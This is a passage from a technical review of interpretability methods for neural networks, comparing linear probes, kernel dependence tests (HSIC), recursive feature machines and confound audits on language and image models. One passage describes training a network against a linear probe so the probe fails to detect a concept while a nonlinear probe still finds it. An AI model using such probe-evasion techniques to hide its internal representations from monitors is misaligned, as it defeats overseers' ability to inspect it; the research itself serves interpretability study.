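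The usual check on a ranking is to train a classifier on the top neurons, but Fan and colleagues found this check uninformative. For parts of speech in BERT, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen neurons was right 81% of the time, compared with 91 to 95% for one trained on 30 selected neurons. With 100 neurons, random selection reached 92%. The check also favoured rankings from probe weights, which come from the same kind of classifier.

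They therefore scored each method by how well its top neurons agreed with the choices of all the methods combined. The difference in averages scored highest, with an average overlap of 0.53, and the normal-distribution method scored lowest, with 0.17. High agreement doesn't show that a method is accurate, because four of the six methods measure linear relations and would all miss a neuron with a two-sided code. The normal-distribution method can detect a difference in spread, but choosing a neuron for that reason would lower its score. Its low score may mean that it chose badly or that it found neurons the other methods can't detect.

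Sparse probing fits a classifier limited to a few neurons, which makes it a linear counterpart to choosing a set of features by HSIC. Knauer and colleagues report that sparse probes missed the most selective neuron-diagnosis pairs, and conclude that finding them requires an exhaustive search. But the exhaustive search was bound to do best in their comparison, because it ranked pairs by the same two measures used to judge the results. Sparse probes select neurons that predict well together, and a neuron can improve the joint prediction without being selective for one diagnosis.

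### Graphs over latents

If latents overlap as much as these examples suggest, it may help to map the relations between them before looking for a concept. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) used correlations to link similar latents in different layers of GPT-2 small. However, correlation also links two latents that have no direct relation but both depend on a third.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) tries to remove such indirect links. After a screening step narrows down the possible neighbours, the method uses lasso regression to predict each latent from the others and draws a link where the weight isn't zero. Repeating this on resampled data shows which links are stable, and a comparison with a null model shows how many would appear by chance. The graphs for Google's Gemma models were sparse and stable, and many neighbouring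 latents had related meanings. Neither raw correlations between latents nor similarity of their directions explained the links well.

These are still linear relations. A zero weight implies conditional independence if the variables are jointly normal, but latents that are mostly zero are far from normal, so the graph can miss a dependence that a kernel measure would detect. The links also connect latents to each other, not to a labelled concept. A researcher could reduce the number of tests by using the graph to group near-duplicates and then testing each group with HSIC as a single candidate. Even a strong link needn't correspond to a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, six of the 120 overlaps had no describable pattern, even where two latents fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

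## Measurements on trained networks: linear and nonlinear detectors compared

A linear probe can't detect concepts stored in two-sided or exclusive-or codes, but this matters in practice only if trained networks use such codes for concepts that people want to find. To check, researchers train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compare their scores on held-out inputs. If the nonlinear probe scores much higher, the activations contain information about the concept that a weighted sum of them doesn't capture.

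### Seventeen concepts in three language models

Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, ran this check for 17 concepts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral). The concepts include toxicity, academic tone, hedging and the sentiment of film reviews. Most have about 700 training passages with the concept and 700 without, typically 300 to 500 tokens long. The benchmark is mainly about pooling, which turns the activations of a passage's tokens into a single vector. For the linearity check, Agarwal averaged the activations over all tokens at one layer per model, then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the averages.

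Agarwal decided in advance to call a concept nonlinear if the small network's AUROC exceeded the linear probe's by at least 0.03, though one figure uses 0.02. Six of the 17 concepts met this criterion in Llama and Gemma: film-review sentiment, toxicity, deference, frustration, legal formality and negation density. Five met it in Mistral, where sentiment fell just short with a gap of 0.027. However, Agarwal also reports that the small network did worse than the linear probe on legal formality and negation density. This contradicts the claim that those two concepts met the criterion, so the evidence supports four nonlinear concepts in Llama and Gemma and three in Mistral.

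Linear methods detected these four concepts. Their average AUROC on the benchmark's main linear measure was between 0.70 and 0.90, where chance is 0.5. The six easiest concepts scored above 0.90, which left the small network little room to do better. For the easiest, whether a passage describes a plan, the linear average was 0.96, so the small network would have needed 0.99 to lead by 0.03.

A gap of 0.03 is also small compared with the effect of pooling. On the concepts of intermediate difficulty, Agarwal raised the linear AUROC by between 0.042 and 0.113 by averaging over the whole passage in segments instead of using only the last token. Some of the small network's advantage may therefore come from how the tokens were combined. For example, a long film review may praise the acting and criticise the plot, and its average activation mixes the two. On the one-sentence reviews that Di Palma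 and colleagues used, a nonlinear support vector machine did about as well as a linear one in the middle layers.

### Scores below chance

The five hardest concepts were causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density. The average AUROC for four of the five was between 0.39 and 0.41. These scores are clearly below chance, because with 700 passages in each class, chance alone would usually keep an AUROC within 0.03 of 0.5. Agarwal, however, describes both probes as near chance on all five concepts and concludes that the layers don't represent them well enough for any detector to find.

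The low scores may come from how Agarwal built the dataset. For all five concepts, the negative passages are rewrites of the positive ones with the relevant words removed or replaced, such as "because" for causation. If cross-validation puts a passage in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, a detector that has partly memorised the passage will match the rewrite to it and assign the same label, which is always wrong. The small network can memorise more than the linear probe, so it should score even lower, and it did, by up to 0.18. Two other concepts with rewritten passages, frustration and conditionality, scored above 0.70, perhaps because the rewriting changed those passages more. If this explanation is right, the low scores are weak evidence about whether the layers represent the concepts. Keeping each passage and its rewrite in the same fold would show whether it is right.

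Pairs would also be a problem for an HSIC test that shuffles the labels freely. Every topic appears once in each class, so the real classes are more alike than shuffled ones and the test would rarely detect anything. Swapping labels only within pairs avoids this and can make the test far more sensitive. If the standard deviation of a neuron's within-pair difference is one tenth of the neuron's standard deviation across passages, a paired comparison can detect a shift about 14 times smaller than an unpaired one can.

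### A concept coded by distance

A much clearer gap occurs in a small text classifier published as a puzzle by BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. The classifier predicts whether a short text has each of eight properties, such as being a question or mentioning food, a person or a country, with more than 95% accuracy on each. At its second layer, which has 64 neurons, linear probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For the eighth, "country", the linear probe scores 0.487, while a small neural network scores 0.987.

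Several simpler explanations for the gap fail. No AND, OR or exclusive-or of two other labels matches the country label more than 51.2% of the time. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean is right 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector does better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. A logistic regression on the first eight principal components, their squares and their products reaches 0.973, and most of that performance comes from a single axis.

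That axis is close to the linear probe's food direction (cosine 0.87). The projection onto the food direction is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't, and it is closer to zero when the text mentions a country. The squared projection alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two labels are almost unrelated in the data, so the network stores two independent concepts along one direction.

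A simplified version of this axis shows how HSIC would score it. Suppose the projections are −3, −1, 1 and 3, all equally common, with food at 1 and 3 and a country at −1 and 1. With a linear kernel, HSIC is positive for food and zero for country. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 2, the median distance in a large sample, it is 0.073 for food and 0.035 for country. Food scores about twice as high, even though the projection completely determines both labels. The function *f* from the theory section, which compares an activation's average similarity to the two classes, shows how the codes differ. For country, *f* is 0.43 at −1 and 1 but −0.13 at −3 and 3, so it peaks in the middle. For food, it is positive at 1 and 3 and negative at −3 and −1.

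The puzzle shows that a trained network can encode a concept so that linear probes miss it, without losing accuracy. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people set puzzles about networks that contain something to find. Developers can also train a network to do this deliberately. In a follow-up experiment, a linear probe was trained alongside the network to detect "country" from two dedicated neurons. The earlier layers received the probe's training signal with the sign reversed, so they learned to make the probe fail. The resulting network identified countries with 95% accuracy. On the two neurons, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.97 for a small neural network. The texts that mentioned a country formed two separate clusters, with the other texts between them.

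### A syntax probe with a Gaussian kernel

An older result seemed to show nonlinear coding in a model that nobody had designed as a puzzle. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, studied how BERT, an early language model, represents grammar. Grammarians can draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the words it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning had introduced a linear probe for this structure in 2019. It learns a matrix *B* such that the distance

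*r* = ‖*Ba* − *Ba*′‖

between the transformed activations of two words approximates their distance in the tree. White and colleagues replaced *r* with the distance that a Gaussian kernel implies,

√(2 − 2 exp(−*r*²/2σ²)),

which adds flexibility without adding parameters to *B*. They also tried a polynomial kernel. The table gives the percentage of tree links that each probe recovered in the multilingual version of BERT.

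| Language | Linear | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 59.7 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 67.6 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 54.4 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 55.3 |

The Gaussian kernel did better in all six languages, and each improvement was statistically significant. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly. They suggest that the Gaussian kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which also applies an exponential function to a measure of similarity.

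The conclusion about nonlinear coding does not follow. For any given *B*, the Gaussian distance increases whenever *r* increases. The recovered tree is the one with the smallest total distance, and it depends only on the order of the distances. A linear probe with the same *B* would therefore recover the same tree, so the improvement must come from how training chooses *B*.

The Gaussian distance can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, while the tree distance is 1 for linked words and at least 2 for all others. The probe therefore mostly learns to tell linked words from unlinked ones, which is what the score in the table measures. The linear probe also has to learn longer distances, such as whether two words are six or seven links apart. White and colleagues point out that their probe concentrates on nearby words. On a score that uses the order of all distances in a sentence, the Gaussian kernel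 did better than the linear probe in only three of the six languages. The polynomial kernel can change the order of the distances, so it is a real test of nonlinear coding. It recovered more links than the linear probe only in English and Tamil.

In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified these probes and again found that a Gaussian kernel worked better than the linear probe on BERT. If their kernel distance also rises steadily with the linear one, their result has the same explanation.

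### Concept activation regions

A nonlinear detector is more useful if it also shows where in the activation space the concept lies. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) does this by replacing the linear probe's direction with a region. Its "concept density" is the same function *f* as in the puzzle example. The region where *f* is positive is a natural choice for the concept, and it may have several separate parts.

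Computing the density requires comparing each new activation with every stored example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which needs only some of the examples, and use its boundary to define the region. They tested the method on three image and signal classifiers that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. The concepts included whether a digit contains a loop and the colour of a bird's wings. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, the regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than a linear probe, especially in the last layers.

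They explain the gap with an example. A classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras needs a last layer in which flat boundaries separate the four classes. The concept "stripes" covers tigers and zebras, and if these occupy opposite corners of a square, no flat boundary separates them from lions and cows. This can happen only if the layer arranges the classes in very few dimensions. Four tight clusters in general position in three dimensions form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two of its corners from the other two. Crabbé and van der Schaar likewise link the linear probe's poor results to the last layers having few dimensions. The hidden layers of a language model have thousands of dimensions, so the gap may not occur there.

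A second result is less decisive than it looks, because the two scores it compares measure different things. For each class and concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar computed the share of the class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Across classes and concepts, this score's correlation with the true share of examples that have the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the established score based on a linear probe, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But the linear score measures how often a small step in the concept's direction would raise the predicted probability of the class, and examples of a class can have a concept that doesn't affect that probability. A fair comparison would count how many examples of each class lie on the concept's side of the linear boundary.

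Crabbé and van der Schaar also used their method with a linear kernel. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and tested whether a support vector machine could separate the five grades doctors give these tumours, using the network's activations. It was right 90 to 100% of the time.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, applied the method to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The task was to predict whether the next word of an unfinished sentence would be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They proceeded in four steps:

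1. For each sentence and layer, estimate how much each of the 14,336 neurons in the feed-forward part contributes to the model's prediction, and keep the top 5%.
2. For each part of speech, select the 100 neurons that appear most often among the top 5%.
3. Discard neurons whose appearances are not significantly related to the part of speech.
4. On new sentences, record a 1 for each remaining neuron that is among the top 5% and a 0 otherwise, and train support vector machines on these lists.

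The linear and nonlinear support vector machines performed similarly, with no significant difference. The linear one averaged 84% accuracy across the 32 layers and had 91% accuracy in the last layer, where it used only 97 neurons. Always guessing "noun" would give about 42% accuracy.

This result is weaker evidence for linear coding than it appears. The inputs are zeros and ones, so they can't contain a two-sided code, in which the size of an activation matters. A neuron's contribution also depends on the model's prediction as well as the activations, so each list already contains some information about the next word. Saki Norouzi and colleagues show that flags for influential neurons predict the part of speech without a nonlinear boundary, but this doesn't show that the activations encode it linearly.

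### Recursive feature machines

In *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), a nonlinear predictor serves to find directions. The method, called a recursive feature machine, measures the distance between two activation vectors as

√((*a* − *a*′)ᵀ*M*(*a* − *a*′)),

where the matrix *M* determines how much each direction counts. It begins with *M* equal to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance, and then repeats two steps:

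1. Fit a kernel regression that predicts the concept label from each input's similarity to the training inputs. The similarity is exp(−distance/*L*), where *L* is the bandwidth.
2. Compute the gradient ∇*f* of the fitted function at every training input, and replace *M* with the average of ∇*f*∇*f*ᵀ.

The new *M* stretches the space along directions in which the prediction changes and shrinks it along the others. After a few rounds, its leading eigenvectors are the directions that matter most for the concept.

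These directions can include the axis of a two-sided code. The prediction falls as the "emotional" neuron's activation rises towards zero and rises again above zero, so the slopes on the two sides cancel. *M* keeps the neuron because it uses the squares of the slopes, which don't cancel. The method also addresses the main weakness of a Gaussian kernel on a whole layer, which is that thousands of irrelevant neurons dominate the distances. A researcher could use the learned *M* in an HSIC test, as long as the test uses different inputs from those used to learn *M*.

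Beaglehole and colleagues compared the method with linear probes on benchmarks for hallucinations, harmful requests, toxicity and truthfulness. The table gives results for the best single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The first four rows show accuracy in per cent, and the last three show the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positive cases detected.

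| Benchmark | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| AgentHarm | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The nonlinear method was clearly better on general hallucinations, where it had to reuse directions learned from question answering. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, its lead was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The last three benchmarks also covered a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a Gemma model. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the recursive feature machine beat both linear probes four times, lost to at least one four times and tied for best once. Its largest lead was on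 harmful requests in the larger Llama (0.850 against 0.731), and it did worse on toxicity in all three models.

Combining layers often helped more than using a nonlinear predictor. For general hallucinations, a linear regression on directions from all layers reached 84.0%, compared with 78.6% for the best single layer. Finding the directions with recursive feature machines instead of linear regression raised this only to 84.6%.

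Beaglehole and colleagues regard their results as further evidence that models represent many concepts linearly, since one or a few directions per layer were enough. Their method would probably have detected a strong two-sided code, but a linear regression on the projections could not have used it. They also use the directions to steer models, which is a separate test from detection. The work appeared in *Science* in February 2026, as MIT News reported.

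### HSIC on trained networks

Few studies apply both HSIC and a linear probe to the same concept in the same trained network. The comparisons above are between trained nonlinear and linear predictors, and a predictor's accuracy differs from a dependence score. No one has published a count of how often HSIC detects a concept that a linear probe misses.

One benchmark result comes close to a comparison for the linear kernel. With this kernel, the function *f* ranks inputs by projecting them onto the difference between the class means. Agarwal compared this direction with the weights of a logistic regression across all 17 concepts, three models and 19 ways of pooling. The average AUROC was 0.737 for the difference in means and 0.731 for logistic regression, so a direction computed from only two averages did about as well as a trained probe. However, these results include the concepts with paired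 passages, and memorising those passages may have hurt logistic regression more than the difference in means.

Researchers who compute HSIC on hidden states usually do so for purposes other than finding concept-related features. *HIDE* (2025), for example, detects hallucinations by measuring the dependence between a language model's hidden states for the prompt and those for its answer. A low score suggests that the answer has little to do with the prompt. HIDE compares activations with each other, without concept labels, and scores each answer, whereas a search for a concept compares activations with human labels and scores a part of the network over many inputs. A low HIDE score therefore doesn't show that some neuron or direction represents "hallucination". To find that out, a researcher would need to label many answers as true or false and test each candidate feature against the labels.

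Normalised HSIC is also commonly used to compare two layers or two networks on the same inputs. This comparison doesn't involve the concept either. Two layers can score high because both represent sentence length, and we could not tell this from the score.

### Does the detector compute the concept itself?

The usual objection to nonlinear probes is that they may memorise labels or compute the concept themselves, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests for memorising by giving each word a random label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The control works only because the same words occur in the training and test sets. If every test passage is new, no probe can predict its random label, and for a balanced concept every probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus 50%. White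 and colleagues avoided selectivity for a similar reason, since their task concerns sentence structure.

Selectivity also doesn't show whether the probe or the language model computes the concept. A neural network probe that learns the exclusive-or in the negation example will do no better than chance on random labels if it is too small to memorise them. Its selectivity is therefore high, whether or not the language model ever combines the two neurons.

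Voita and Titov proposed a different measure in 2020, based on description length. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, another has only the activations, and the first wants to send the second the labels in as few bits as possible. They divide the data into blocks. The first block of *t*₁ labels costs log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of classes. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, so that a label costs few bits if the probe considers it likely. The total is

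*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ p(*y* | *a*),

where the sum covers all labels after the first block and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 1 bit each. If a linear probe learns the concept from those 100 and then needs 0.2 bits per label, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. A nonlinear probe may need 0.9 bits for each of the next 400 labels before it also reaches 0.2, for a total of 100 + 400 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.2 = 560 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the nonlinear probe needed many more examples, which suggests that it had to construct the concept itself. If the nonlinear probe had the shorter description instead, it would have found something both present and easy to extract. The measure still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data.

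HSIC with a fixed kernel avoids the part of the objection about memorising. The score does contain a kind of predictor, the function *f*, but the permutation test uses the same kernel on each shuffled set of labels, so the shuffled scores reflect the same capacity to fit. Each shuffle therefore serves as a control task and, unlike the original control task, works for passages as well as words.

A Gaussian kernel is also more sensitive to simple codes. Suppose *m* neurons are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when an odd number of them are active. For one neuron this is a linear code, and for two it is the exclusive-or. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is 4((1 − *q*)/2)^*m*, where *q* = exp(−1/2) = 0.607. This is 0.79 for one neuron, 0.155 for two, 0.030 for three and 0.006 for four. Each additional neuron makes the signal about five times smaller, so HSIC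 needs much more data to detect a relation that takes more steps to compute. With enough data it will still detect one, so a significant result doesn't show how complicated the relation is.

The objection that the detector computes the concept itself applies fully to HSIC, as in the negation example. In the puzzle network, there are good reasons to think that the network itself encodes "country". The direction that reveals "country" came from a probe trained on food labels, so squaring was the only step added. The network's final layer also identifies countries correctly, using only information that passes through the layer being tested. Most concepts that researchers test in language models are not among the model's outputs, so no similar check is available for them.

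Gaussian HSIC's sensitivity to scale is also a problem here, because a neuron's scale can be arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on that neuron by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. An unpenalised linear probe's score also stays the same, but the HSIC score changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that changes that preserve all distances, such as rotations, do not affect their regions. The same is true of HSIC, but neither method has this guarantee when single neurons are rescaled.

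A useful baseline is to run the same kernel test on the word embeddings that enter the network, or on the same layer of an untrained copy, with each neuron scaled to unit variance and the bandwidth set by the same rule. If the test detects the concept just as easily there, the relation was already present in the input, so detecting it in the trained layer reveals little about what the network learned.

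## Audits with planted or measured confounds

HSIC measures whether activations and labels are related in a particular dataset, whatever the reason. If the labels are also related to a confound, meaning some other property such as topic or text length, HSIC will also pick out features that represent only the confound. Researchers have studied this problem by planting confounds in datasets and by measuring those already there.

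### A feature that represents only the topic

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are about documentaries and half are about horror films, and that 80% of the documentary reviews and 20% of the horror reviews are positive. One neuron outputs 1 for documentary reviews and 0 for horror reviews, regardless of sentiment.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary (activation 1) | 40% | 10% |
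| Horror film (activation 0) | 10% | 40% |

The covariance between activation and sentiment is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a probe on this neuron would classify sentiment correctly 80% of the time. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1) is 0.018, close to the 0.022 for the "emotional" neuron in the four-sentence example, where the neuron completely determined its label. The ordinary permutation test would have a 50% chance of detecting the relation with about a dozen reviews.

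The detection is correct, because activation and sentiment are dependent in these data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the neuron represents sentiment. Among documentaries, the activation is always 1, so its covariance with sentiment is zero, and so is HSIC with any kernel. Both are also zero among horror films. Activation and sentiment are therefore conditionally independent given the topic.

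No choice of kernel can filter out the confound. Let ν₁ and ν₀ be the average feature vectors for documentaries and horror films. Positive reviews are a mixture of 80% documentaries and 20% horror films, and negative reviews are the reverse, so

μ₁ − μ₀ = (0.8ν₁ + 0.2ν₀) − (0.2ν₁ + 0.8ν₀) = 0.6(ν₁ − ν₀).

The squared MMD for sentiment is therefore 0.36 times the squared MMD for topic, where 0.36 is the squared correlation between topic and sentiment. The same factor applies to HSIC because both labels are balanced. This factor applies to every feature related to sentiment only through the topic.

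### Why sensitive measures find more confounds

A linear probe misses some confounds for the same reason it misses some concepts. Suppose the neuron has a two-sided code for the topic: it activates at −1 or 1 equally often for documentaries and at 0 for horror films. Its covariance with sentiment is zero, so a linear probe on this neuron finds nothing. Gaussian HSIC is 0.36 × 0.022, or 0.008, which would be significant with enough data. A kernel that can detect two-sided codes for a concept can also detect them for anything correlated with that concept.

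Larger datasets have a similar effect. If 55% of the documentary reviews and 45% of the horror reviews are positive, the topic neuron predicts sentiment correctly only 55% of the time. With 6,920 reviews, the size of the training set in the sentiment example, a permutation test would almost certainly still detect this dependence. Real datasets have many small imbalances like this, in length, punctuation or source. A significant HSIC is therefore close to guaranteed for a whole layer and a large dataset, and is weak evidence that the layer represents the concept.

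### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, planted confounds to measure how far probes go wrong, and proposed a method that considers all labelled concepts together. ICON (short for Independent Canonical Concepts) divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome the network was trained to predict, and an unexplained remainder. It works as follows:

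1. Standardise the activations, the concept labels and the outcome.
2. Find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts (including the outcome) that have the largest covariance. Subtract what the two sums explain, and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, sort the concepts by the size of their weights and use them in that order to predict the activation sum. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts before it left unexplained.

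The total squared covariance in the second step is the linear HSIC between the layer and the set of concepts, so ICON starts from a linear dependence score and attributes it to individual concepts. In the film example, the neuron has a higher covariance with topic than with sentiment, so ICON takes topic first and assigns it all of the variance, leaving none for sentiment. If the topics are not labelled, ICON assigns 36% of the variance to sentiment, because it can adjust only for confounds on its list.

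Rane and colleagues first tested the method on simulated 64 × 64-pixel images, for which they controlled every cause of the image and the outcome. They determined a concept's true importance by changing it in the simulator and measuring how much of a layer's variance the change accounted for. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the activations. The other 85 had an importance of exactly zero, although most could be correlated with one of the 15. The comparison covered 90 trained networks, and each audit used 500 test images and 30 randomly chosen concepts.

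As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for the irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. In the two internal layers before the output, ICON's total error was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods in each layer. An error of 0.34 means that ICON misassigned about a third of the importance. At the output, which is a single number, an ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). Like ICON, the regression adjusts for the other concepts, but in the last internal layer it needed about 5,000 images to reach the error that ICON reached with a few hundred.

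For a more realistic test, the researchers inserted a microscope lens into photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They trained ten copies of an image classifier, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, depending on the copy. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks learned to rely on it. They then took the network trained without the lens and audited it on nine datasets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON's score stayed below 1%. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total across 18 concepts and diagnoses, about twice what an even split would give. A timestamp absent from all the training images gave similar results when it was correlated with the lens.

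The clean network's early layers encoded the lens because it was visible in the images, but later layers filtered it out. ICON's shares are comparable between layers, which makes this pattern easy to see.

ICON gives irrelevant concepts low scores partly because its rule for shared variance favours the dominant concept. Suppose two standardised concepts have a correlation of 0.6 and a neuron computes the first plus 0.8 times the second. ICON gives the first concept 84% of the variance and the second 16%. The audit of the ten networks that had learned the lens shortcut to different degrees used data with the lens in only 10% of melanoma images, where the correlation is weak. At a correlation of 0.94, the same rule might hide a shortcut that a network had learned.

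Two brain-scan studies give some independent support for ICON's attributions. In a network that predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. Accuracy fell to 53.3% when Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, although the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. In a network that estimated age, ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to true age and under 1% to the other listed concepts combined. A conditional-independence test checked eight other concepts, each with age and the remaining seven held fixed, and found that the estimate depended on three of them. These were the three that ICON ranked highest after age. They did not include employment status, which the linear probe ranked highest.

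ICON is linear, so it can't replace a nonlinear measure. On the simplified food-and-country axis from the previous section, ICON would attribute 80% of the variance to food and none to country, leaving 20% unexplained. A large unexplained share may therefore come from a nonlinear code or from an unlisted concept, and ICON doesn't distinguish the two. Rane and colleagues suggest a kernel version of the method as future work.

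### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Even perfect held-out accuracy doesn't reveal a confound when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) describes two scores for a yes-or-no concept T, one equal to T and the other equal to T + αN, where N is a correlated property and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 1 or 1.5 for inputs with the concept and 0 or 0.5 for inputs without it. Both scores rank every positive input above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N changes and T stays the same.

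Klein, who calls N a nuisance, measured how much real probes respond to it. The probes were trained on averaged activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the nuisance matched the concept 90% of the time. Klein edited the test texts to change only the nuisance. In restaurant reviews, for example, the edit reversed the opinion of the food and left the opinion of the service alone. Sensitivity is the average shift in the probe's score divided by the score gap between the concept's two classes, so 0.5 means editing the nuisance moves the score half as far as changing the concept would.

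The table gives the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

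A researcher who picks a probe by accuracy could therefore get one that responds several times more strongly to the nuisance than an equally accurate alternative. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to the nuisance, as the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

The probes' sensitivity seems to come from the artificial correlation in the training data rather than from natural associations between words and sentiment. In ordinary product reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both. Yet with the same artificial correlation in the training data, the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation. When Klein trained on data without the correlation, the average shift nearly vanished for gender, negation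 and the first person. It fell but did not vanish for the restaurant reviews, where food and service opinions have similar directions in the activations (cosine 0.65 to 0.83).

Klein also found a low-compute way to choose better probes. It compares probes only on the development examples in which concept and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food, and picks the one that ranks these best. This lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 wherever the probe chosen the usual way was sensitive, and reduced average AUROC by at most 0.012. Removing the nuisance's linear directions before training helped further. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, combining the two steps reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34, which is still considerable.

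Two language models judged whether each edit had changed nothing but the nuisance, and they accepted only 41% of the 210 restaurant edits. Klein tested only linear readouts, so we don't know whether nonlinear probes or kernel scores are more sensitive to nuisances in these settings. A researcher could run the same experiment for HSIC by editing the text and measuring how much the value of the function *f* behind the score changes.

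### Latents learned from correlated concepts

Sparse autoencoders learn without concept labels, but correlations in their training data may still lead them to merge two concepts into one latent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 382,459 sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers controlled how strongly positive sentiment correlated with the science domain by repeating some sentences more often. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, and linear probes for comparison, on activations from two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

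Each method's score was the correlation between a concept and either its best single latent or the output of its probe. The probes scored highest until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9, although their scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady score even when the two concepts always occurred together. Most latents responded to only one concept, but a concept was usually spread over several latents, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. A search for the single latent with the highest dependence score would miss most of these latents.

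The researchers then tested whether latents that appear to represent separate concepts also affect those concepts separately. For each concept, they took the most correlated latent, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts.

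| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (fixed number of active latents) | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one. Selectivity was low even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in training, and a higher correlation did not consistently reduce it, so confounded training data can't be the main cause.

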